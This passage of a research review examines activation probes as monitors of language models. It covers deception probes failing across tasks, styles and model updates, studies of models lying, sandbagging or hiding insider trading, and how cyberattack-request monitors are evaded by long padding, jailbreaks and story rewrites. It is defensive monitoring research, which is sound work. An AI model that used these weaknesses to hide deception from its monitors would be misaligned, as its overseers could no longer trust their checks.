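According to the formula, an accurate early reading can become outdated as more examples are added. The correct probability in the table is 0.12 after four examples, but it rises to 0.88 if 32 more of the same kind follow.

The two accounts overlap, because a belief about a persona is a belief about which role the model is playing. When two people argue in one transcript, a model that tracks who speaks next should switch at every turn. The swings are therefore consistent with the model updating a belief about the speaker, but they count against it changing its mind about the world. The accounts do conflict over steering. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds the same amount to the log odds in every context, so its effect should never reverse, but it did after the chakras conversation. The experiments used different models,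 concepts and methods of finding the direction, so this one reversal limits how widely the formula applies more than it refutes it.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied similar changes in larger commercial models through their answers alone. They asked each model for its position, had it debate, read or do research, and asked again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its actions. A probe that accurately predicted what Claude would say about an issue could thus miss many changes in what it would do. Under persuasion, stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions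 continued to change as the conversation went on.

Two models had answered the safety queries differently, so answers to these queries were probably easier to shift than most. Changes were smaller in the reading experiments, where nobody argued with the model. Grok 4, the most affected, changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions after reading long texts. Geng and colleagues then tried to find out which sentences were responsible by hiding up to 200 of those most closely related to each question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its positions after reading conservative texts, both with the full text and with 200 sentences hidden. For other combinations of model and text, the share of changed positions rose or fell without a clear pattern.

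Removing specific arguments, such as those about gun control, didn't reduce the effect, as it should have if the model had been responding to them. This suggests that the overall voice of the text matters more, which fits the idea that the model infers a role. However, the test covered only ten political topics, and the sentences left in a whole book may still contain plenty of relevant argument. Geng and colleagues didn't examine activations, so we can't tell from their results whether a probe would have detected the changes.

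### Representations that build up over the context

A context can also give a familiar word a new representation. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to the points of a grid or ring, then gave a model the sequence of words visited by a random walk through those points. Because the words are unrelated, the model can learn which ones are neighbours only from the prompt. According to *Representations in Motion* (2026), the model's representations reorganise towards the structure that the context specifies. Lampinen and colleagues note that the changes in their conversations can happen faster and with much more natural text.

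Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that common interpretability tools leave such changes out by design. They focus on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the activation xₜ at token t, with the dictionary D and feature strengths zₜ, training minimises

Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)],

where R penalises the use of many features and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each token has its own term, and nothing connects one token's features to the next token's. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent and that the number needed stays about the same throughout the text.

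Measurements on two language models contradict both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and a combination of the previous 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next token's activation. Lubana and colleagues prove that when an activation needs more features than the autoencoder allows, almost identical activations can receive different sets of features, so a feature might switch off even though the concept it seemed to represent is still there.

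Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. Only the new part has to be independent from token to token. The predictable part captured slowly changing information, such as the events of a story and the alternation between user and assistant. It might also contain information about the role a model is playing, but these experiments don't test whether using it would correct a reversed truth probe or improve forecasts of later outputs.

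Linear probes have a related limitation, because they apply the same weights at every token. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for answers on the "factual" side and −1 for answers on the other side, and the second is 1 in a normal conversation and −1 in one that reverses the direction. True answers then have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe on these numbers can be right in both conversations, however much training data it has. A small neural network could separate them by reversing the sign of the first number when the second is −1. A linear probe could also succeed if some other direction in the activations represented truth the same way in both conversations. The retrained probe used such a direction for opposite day, but it failed in the later conversations.

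A fixed probe can work well throughout a changing text if the value it predicts changes with the text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate their happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They also had the model read the stories without any questions and saved its activations at the end of each sentence, as Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* explains. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings accurately on held-out data. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures there and rescues them, and the probe readings fall and rise again with the ratings. Steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings in the same direction, so the model appears to use this information.

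Two differences from the factuality experiments may explain the probes' success. *Stories in Space* trains the probes on activations from every stage of many stories, labeled with the model's rating at that stage, which can change as the story does. The emotion is also largely visible in the text, so a classifier that read only the story might do nearly as well. The probes predict the rating the model would give at the current point in the story, not later ones. A reading of high happiness before the hero falls is correct, but it doesn't predict the rating two sentences later.

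### When behaviour persists

Conversations can also make a model more predictable, because it tends to repeat its earlier behaviour. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this for refusals, hallucinations (false answers to factual questions) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion). They gave three open-weight models sequences of similar questions, let the models write their own answers, and counted how often a model that showed one of these behaviours in one turn showed it again in the next.

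Write + for a turn with the behaviour and − for a turn without it. Their measure of persistence is

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −).

If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should mostly refuse, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying. They therefore complied 67% of the time after complying, so the trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57.

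Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the difference the previous turn makes, here 57 percentage points. If only the previous turn matters, this difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, falling to 32 points after two turns, 19 after three and 6 after five. For hallucinations on the TriviaQA dataset, the trace was 1.12, so a difference of 12 points after one turn would fall to about 1 after two. Simhi and colleagues found that earlier turns also have a small influence, so the real decline is probably slower. Even so, the model's behaviour in one turn is a weak predictor of its behaviour many turns later.

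Some of this persistence may come from the questions, because a model will often refuse two similar harmful requests in a row even if it ignores its history. Simhi and colleagues checked this with Llama-3.1-8B by comparing its answers to the same question after different previous turns. The traces in the right-hand column are sums of the probabilities they report.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in sequence | Same question, different previous turn |
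|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user gives the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user gives a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The comparison is rough because the left column averages three models, while the right column covers one model and fewer questions. It suggests that conversation history has a real effect, but most of the apparent persistence of refusal comes from asking similar questions in a row. A forecaster can use either source of persistence while the user stays on the topic, but most of the persistence disappeared when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each turn changed the subject.

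Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average activation when it shows a behaviour and its average activation when it doesn't. The angle was largest for refusal, at 34 to 67 degrees, and mostly smallest for hallucination, at 6 to 14 degrees. Across models and datasets, larger angles correlated with larger traces (Spearman's rho = 0.78). They describe this as a geometric trap that confines the model to its earlier behaviour. Their results on shuffled conversations are evidence against a strong version of this claim, because the angles stayed about the same while the persistence largely vanished. A large angle makes refusal easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse again.

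Persistence and reversal can occur in the same conversation. Simhi and colleagues compare each turn with the one before it, whereas Lampinen and colleagues compare the end of a conversation with an empty context. If a chatbot gradually takes on the role of a spiritual teacher, each reply may resemble the last while the final one contradicts what the model would have said at the start. A probe reading taken before the model adopts the role then wrongly predicts its answers to questions about chakras, though not to most questions about basic science. A reading taken afterwards should be more useful as long as the topic and role stay the same. In the scripted argument, the role changed every turn, so even the previous turn's reading was out of date.

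An informal study on a discussion forum, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, measured how quickly a probe reading can become outdated. It used probes for the user's age group in Llama-3.2-3B and 96 conversations in which a user of a different age took over after two messages. When the text announced the change, the probe switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. But when asked to state the user's age group, the model usually answered "child" regardless of who was writing, so the probe's readings would have predicted its answers poorly.

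## Whether a probe trained in one setting works in another

A probe's direction can reverse within one conversation, and the probe may be even less reliable when the whole task changes. Researchers test this by training a probe on one labelled dataset and scoring it on others without retraining. They have tested deception probes most thoroughly, with scores ranging from almost perfect to far worse than guessing. The scores depend heavily on what the datasets have in common.

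### From instructed lies to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reuse the training method and describe it in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The system prompt tells the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers supply a true one as the model's reply, omitting the last five words so that the reply could still end in a truth or a lie. The probe reads only the reply, which has the same words under both system prompts, so it has to detect how the system prompt affects the reply's activations.

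Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive, such as concealing insider trading. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, give an AUROC above 0.998 for distinguishing deceptive responses from control responses. They also report that, in one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1% of the controls missed 4% of the deceptive responses. The controls had nothing to do with deception, so a probe could achieve these excellent scores partly by detecting a response's subject rather than its honesty. Honest answers in similar scenarios make a stricter comparison. For Roleplaying, a set of short scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, Bajwa and Poesio give the original probe's AUROC as 0.964.

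### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test lie detectors on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote, divided into seven datasets. Kretschmar and colleagues evaluated three probes on it. They trained the first on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The second reads the activation at the word "No" after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" They trained the third on the benchmark itself to estimate the best score a probe could reach.

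Only the probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies in HP-KR, a dataset that uses questions about hazardous knowledge. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the labels in this dataset depend on what the model believes, which Kretschmar and colleagues established separately with neutral prompts. A reply such as "I don't know the answer to the question" is a lie if the model does know, and nobody can tell whether it does from the transcript alone.

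The result means that the activations contain something that separates these lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on instructions to deceive doesn't detect it. The successful probe may be detecting whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it is lying, because among replies that claim ignorance, the lies are exactly those where the model knows the answer.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests whether a probe works better when its training prompts match the kind of deception it has to detect. It trains probes for Gemma-2-9B on prompts that describe different kinds of deception and scores them on ten datasets. For every dataset, at least one of these probes beat a generic honest-or-dishonest probe. With the best probe for each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.797, a gain of 0.108. This is an upper bound because the paper chose the best probes by their test scores.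 A developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't choose that way.

### When transfer is worse than guessing

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a 2026 preprint by Sachin Kumar, reports a larger set of transfer tests on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset has factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or give a deliberately false answer. In another, the model plays characters who deceive. The third contains answers that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. Each dataset has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples, and the probes read the last token of the response.

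At every size, probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples of such lies. The table shows the results when the test data came from a different dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
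| Roleplay | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is much more informative than guessing. The probe's direction still separates the two groups, but a random honest response scores above a random deceptive one about 85% of the time. Reversing every score would therefore give a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.853. Without that reversal, a monitor using this probe would mostly flag honest answers and miss deceptive ones.

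Without labelled examples of the new kind of lie, a developer can't know whether to reverse the probe's scores. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same transfer gives an AUROC of 0.753, and reversing the scores would reduce it to 0.247.

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The table supports this only weakly, since probes trained on roleplay detect instructed lies better at 27 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Kumar also probed each model at a different relative depth, from less than a third of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer. In the two largest models, Kumar retrained probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset and found no average improvement. But the averages in that analysis before the layer change (0.711 and 0.602) don't match the averages of the six transfers in the table (0.575 and 0.418), so it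 is hard to know how much of the failure comes from the choice of layer.

The failed transfers are much better evidence against a universal deception direction than the preprint's other test, in which a probe restricted to the direction of greatest variation in the activations reaches only 0.61 to 0.80. The preprint cites this result to reject the idea that a single direction encodes deception. But every linear probe uses a single direction, including the ones that scored at least 0.998, so the test shows only that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

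### Reading the instruction instead of the lie

When told to lie, the model still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of examples. Kumar kept these examples in the data and scored them separately.

| Model | AUROC, successful lies | AUROC, failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

This probe scores the failed lies like successful lies, whereas a probe for false statements would have scored them like honest answers. It therefore detects the instruction, or the state that the instruction puts the model in, rather than whether the answer is false. The check that sorted the lies makes errors because it only looks for the wording of the correct answer. For example, it counted a response that set the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors put some responses in the wrong group, but a probe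 for false statements would still have separated the two groups to some extent.

A word-frequency classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on the same task, but it evidently didn't have access to the system prompt, which states the instruction. Its score therefore doesn't show that the probe finds something hidden from a reader. Attention can carry the instruction to the last token of the response, where the probe reads it. Kumar suggests that the probe could still be useful for monitoring intent, since it would flag a model that has received deceptive instructions even when its answer is correct. But a developer can usually read the system prompt, so the harder problem is detecting lies that nobody asked the model to tell.

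Bajwa and Poesio found a similar limitation by comparing two test sets. They trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the truncated facts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the AI Liar test set, each of the 27 scenarios has two versions with the same model answer, and the situation in the system prompt determines whether that answer is honest or deceptive. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this set, and the best scored 0.992. In the Roleplaying test set, each pair has the same system prompt and question but different answers, and the best probe scored 0.706.

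Bajwa and Poesio's explanation is that the context defines deception in the training data and AI Liar, whereas the content of the answer defines it in Roleplaying. This makes sense, because a probe that detected only the system prompt would not score the honest answer in a Roleplaying pair differently from the lie. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the same style of training. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to their smaller model. But they cite a study of a different concept, whether a conversation has high stakes, in which the same probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. If size matters as little for deception, it doesn't explain a gap of 0.26.

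High transfer scores can also come from a shared format. *Rift* (2026) trains probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests them on lies about science or history in Qwen2.5-1.5B. All six transfers have an AUROC of 1.000. However, the lies about every subject come from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may detect the template. If they do, changing the subject but keeping the template changes very little of what the probes detect.

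### Training on varied styles

Kumar tested the effect of style by adding a sentence to the system prompt that asked the model to speak in a particular style, such as like a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot. The question and the instruction to tell the truth or lie stayed the same. Across eight styles, the average AUROC of the probes for instructed lies fell to 0.652 in the smallest model, 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues that the probe had learned.

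Kumar then added examples in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at 0.937 and 0.932.

In the largest model, the AUROC on unseen styles rose from 0.485 with a probe at layer 27 to 0.983 with the new probe at layer 34. A probe trained at layer 34 without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same unseen styles. Training on varied styles therefore raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.983, and most of the total improvement seems to come from reading a better layer. Varied data may have contributed to that part too, if styled examples guided the choice of layer. A developer who tested only plain examples would have had no reason to prefer layer 34, because probes at both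 layers separate those almost perfectly.

The improvement on unseen styles is good evidence that narrow training data caused part of the failure. It doesn't show that the new probe detects lying, because every deceptive example still contains an instruction to give a false answer. Training on the added styles may have made the probe more reliable at detecting that instruction.

### Restricting the probe to some components

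Another approach keeps the training data and changes which parts of the activation the probe may use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) apply this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They train on model responses to the Roleplaying scenarios and test on three other datasets. In the first, the model either reports its insider trading or does not. In the second, it has hidden the trading and must answer a direct question about it. In the third, it follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks (sandbagging).

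The method first applies principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and keeps the top 100. A probe restricted to some of these components ignores everything else in the activation, including any cue there that helps only on the training data.

To see how well such a restriction could work, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying, and they measured the final score on examples not used in the selection. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

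They then tried to choose components without any data from the new task. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the training examples with the highest and lowest values and asked it to describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate rounds. One component they kept contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that scored 3 contrasts words about medical leave with words about projects.

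| New dataset | All activations | 19 rated components | Components chosen with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On insider-trading reports, the rated components close 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search that used new labels: (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78. On sandbagging, they close 25% of it. The remaining dataset is little help in judging the method, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there and most ways of choosing components did about as well.

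The right-hand column is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it may seem. Even if two kinds of deception had nothing in common, they would shift about half of the 100 components in the same direction by chance, and a search that uses the new labels could combine some of those components into a useful probe. The rated components don't have this problem, so the rise to 0.881 is better evidence that Roleplaying contains information about deception that an ordinary probe fails to isolate. But that result comes from one model and one training dataset, and only 61 of the insider-trading reports are deceptive.

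### What "reliable" means with few examples

Developers may have only a few real cases of misbehaviour to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem using spam emails and dishonest answers from MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure models to contradict their beliefs. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for honesty.

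Tyagi and Heimersheim use "reliable" in a narrow sense in their title. They measure AUROC, and recall at a 1% false positive rate, on unseen examples. For the main results, these examples come from the same dataset as the training data, and half of them are positive. They set no minimum score for a probe to count as reliable. Their main finding is that using all the negative examples, rather than equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the average AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty.

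This advantage largely disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim made a modest change of setting and applied the email probes to spam text messages. The additional negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall by 0.031. They note that spam is a simple concept for current models and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with complex misbehaviour. Their honesty test is closer to that problem, but it doesn't measure transfer to another kind of lie. A handful of examples may therefore be enough to train a useful probe for more cases of the same kind.

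### Old probes on updated models

A probe can also fail on the same data if the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across four monitoring tasks and six layers, using only probes that had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

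| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Averaged over all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57.1% of comparisons. Probes for harmful requests had large drops in 35.9%. The most stable task was separating unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe, using the XSTest test set, with large drops in 7.9% of comparisons.

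The information usually survived the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h back to the old one, so that the old probe can be applied to Ah. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to regain half its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired. For the two most affected tasks, the repaired probes returned to about their original AUROC.

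*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports smaller changes than Duan, even though the updates were larger. It applies probes trained on base models, which have had no chat training, to versions trained to follow instructions or to imitate another model's outputs. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is consistent with Duan, where the most stable task also came from XSTest. How well a probe works after an update seems to depend on the concept as well as the size of the update.

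A monitor with a stable AUROC can still fail seriously in use, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank prompts, while the monitor flags prompts using a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the monitor flags scores of 4 or more. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking remains perfect, but the monitor now flags two of the three harmless prompts.

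Shire and Kim measured how 16 public model updates changed probes' false positive rates, testing two of the updates on two datasets each. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came with the update from Mistral-7B's base version to its chat version, although the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. An update from one chat version of Mistral to the next lowered the false positive rate, and the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

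Eight of the ten increases were in the nine tests of the study's first phase, which all began with a base model. The second phase mostly covered updates to models that already had chat training. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, since the prompt format also differed. In the nine first-phase tests, rescoring stored harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target, but this doesn't restore detection. With the new threshold, the probe for the chat version of Mistral caught 35.1% of harmful prompts in one dataset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

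All these probes predict a label attached to the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. The label stays the same when the model is updated, but the model's response may change. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful prompts could keep its AUROC, but this did not ensure that the compressed model still refused them. A developer who uses the probe to forecast refusals therefore also has to check the updated model's responses.

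### Narrow data or no common representation

A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail to detect another for two main reasons. The training data may be too narrow to isolate a feature that both kinds share, in which case broader data would help. Or the two kinds may share no such feature, in which case a developer would need a separate probe for each.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have both general and specific directions for truth. They tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. But the probes almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC of about 0.55), in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

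The probes also failed on a dataset where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label true statements as the lies in this dataset, because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, largely because the labels taught it to treat true statements as lies. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether different kinds of ordinary lying share a representation.

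When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. But a probe can also succeed by combining unrelated features. Suppose one kind of lie changes only the first number in an activation, which is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. Another kind changes only the second number, in the same way. A probe trained on the first kind has weights (1, 0) and can't detect the second. Joint training gives (1, 1), which detects both, although the two kinds have nothing in common. The joint probe would still miss a third kind of lie that changes only a third number.

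Ying and colleagues also found a measure that almost perfectly accounts for which probes transfer. For weight vectors a and b, trained on the old and new datasets, and the covariance matrix Σ of the new activations, it is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The similarity between a probe a from the original task and a probe b fitted on the new task is the correlation between their scores on the new data. For example, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the two numbers in each activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the similarity is (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8. It is high because the probes disagree only on the second number, which varies much less than the first. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the vectors. It explains why a probe transfers, but it can't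 replace a test on the new task, since fitting b requires labels from that task.

When a probe performs worse on a new style or model version, the evidence suggests that it was fitted too closely to its original data and that the model's activations still contain the information it was trained to detect. Adding four styles to the training data improved detection in four other styles, and retraining a probe after a model update recovered nearly all of its performance.

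The evidence on different kinds of lies is more mixed. The gain from Yoo and Skapars's rated components supports the idea that they share some representation, because the components were chosen without looking at the new task. Ying and colleagues' comparison of models before and after chat training also supports this. Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. Evidently the two representations overlapped at first and chat training reduced the overlap, so a developer can't assume that the overlap between two kinds of lies is fixed.

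Other results by Ying and colleagues suggest that the model represents different kinds of truth separately. After they removed four general directions from the activations, new probes trained on one kind of truth could still detect that kind but did little better than chance on the others. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced its performance. The general direction may therefore be useful for detecting truth without playing much part in how the model produces its answers.

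Even with broader training data, a test that contains only the kinds of lies used in training can't show whether different kinds of lies share a common representation. A better test would train a probe on several kinds of lies and score it on one left out, as Kumar did with styles. A good score would support a common representation, but a poor one would be harder to interpret because the training data might still be too narrow.

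## Evidence from deployed monitors and realistic agent runs

A deployed monitor has to handle several changes of context at once. Users write longer prompts than those in its training data, spread a request over many turns, or disguise it. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under such conditions. Because these probes classify the user's input, the results show how well they transfer to new inputs but don't measure how well they predict the model's output.

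### Recognising requests for cyberattacks

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini and have to separate requests for help with a cyberattack from other requests. This is difficult because requests for attacks resemble requests for ordinary programming and security work. For instance, a request to explain how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counts as harmless.

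Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, with attacks and harmless examples of both. They used a second set, the validation data, to choose the threshold for flagging a prompt. It contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The test data added four kinds of input that appeared in neither set:

- ordinary prompts padded with code, with an average length of over 900,000 tokens
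- attacks padded in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code
- short attacks altered with known jailbreaks
- short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

The three sets share no prompts. The ordinary short prompts also differ in topic, with none about coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. The threshold was chosen by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless.

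### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A linear probe gives one score per token, but the monitor needs one score per prompt. The simplest solution is mean pooling, which averages the scores:

f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that three tokens score −1, 5 and −1, and that the monitor flags any prompt with a total above 0. The mean is 1, so it flags this prompt. If the user adds 997 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the mean falls to −0.99 and the monitor lets the prompt through. The harmful token still scores 5.

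An attention probe learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, but irrelevant tokens can still outweigh them in a long enough prompt. Each token gets a relevance r, and its weight is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all tokens. If r is 3 for the harmful token and 0 for the others, the harmful token has 91% of the weight in the three-token prompt but only 2% in the longer one, so the weighted average falls from 4.5 to −0.88.

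Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a design called MultiMax, which keeps only the highest score:

f(S) = Σₕ maxⱼ vₕ·yⱼ.

Here yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and each head h has its own scoring vector vₕ. With one head and the three scores above, the result is 5. A second head that scores the same tokens 2, 0 and −1 adds 2, for a total of 7. Adding 997 harmless tokens doesn't change the total unless one of them scores above 5 on the first head or above 2 on the second.

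In a very long prompt, a single harmless token might set off the monitor. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off about 59% of the time. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

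### Results by type of shift

The first table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the last column, classified the prompts from their text, without a probe.

| Harmless inputs | In training data? | Mean pooling | Attention | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
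| Short security questions | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The second shows how many attacks they missed.

| Attacks | In training data? | Mean pooling | Attention | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
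| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Changing how the probe pools activations solved most of the problem with length. The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, compared with 88% for the attention probe, although neither had trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3%, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The activations for long prompts therefore still contained the information needed to detect attacks. However, the long prompts were artificial, with a short request attached to unrelated blocks of text, so a request that develops over a long document could be harder to detect.

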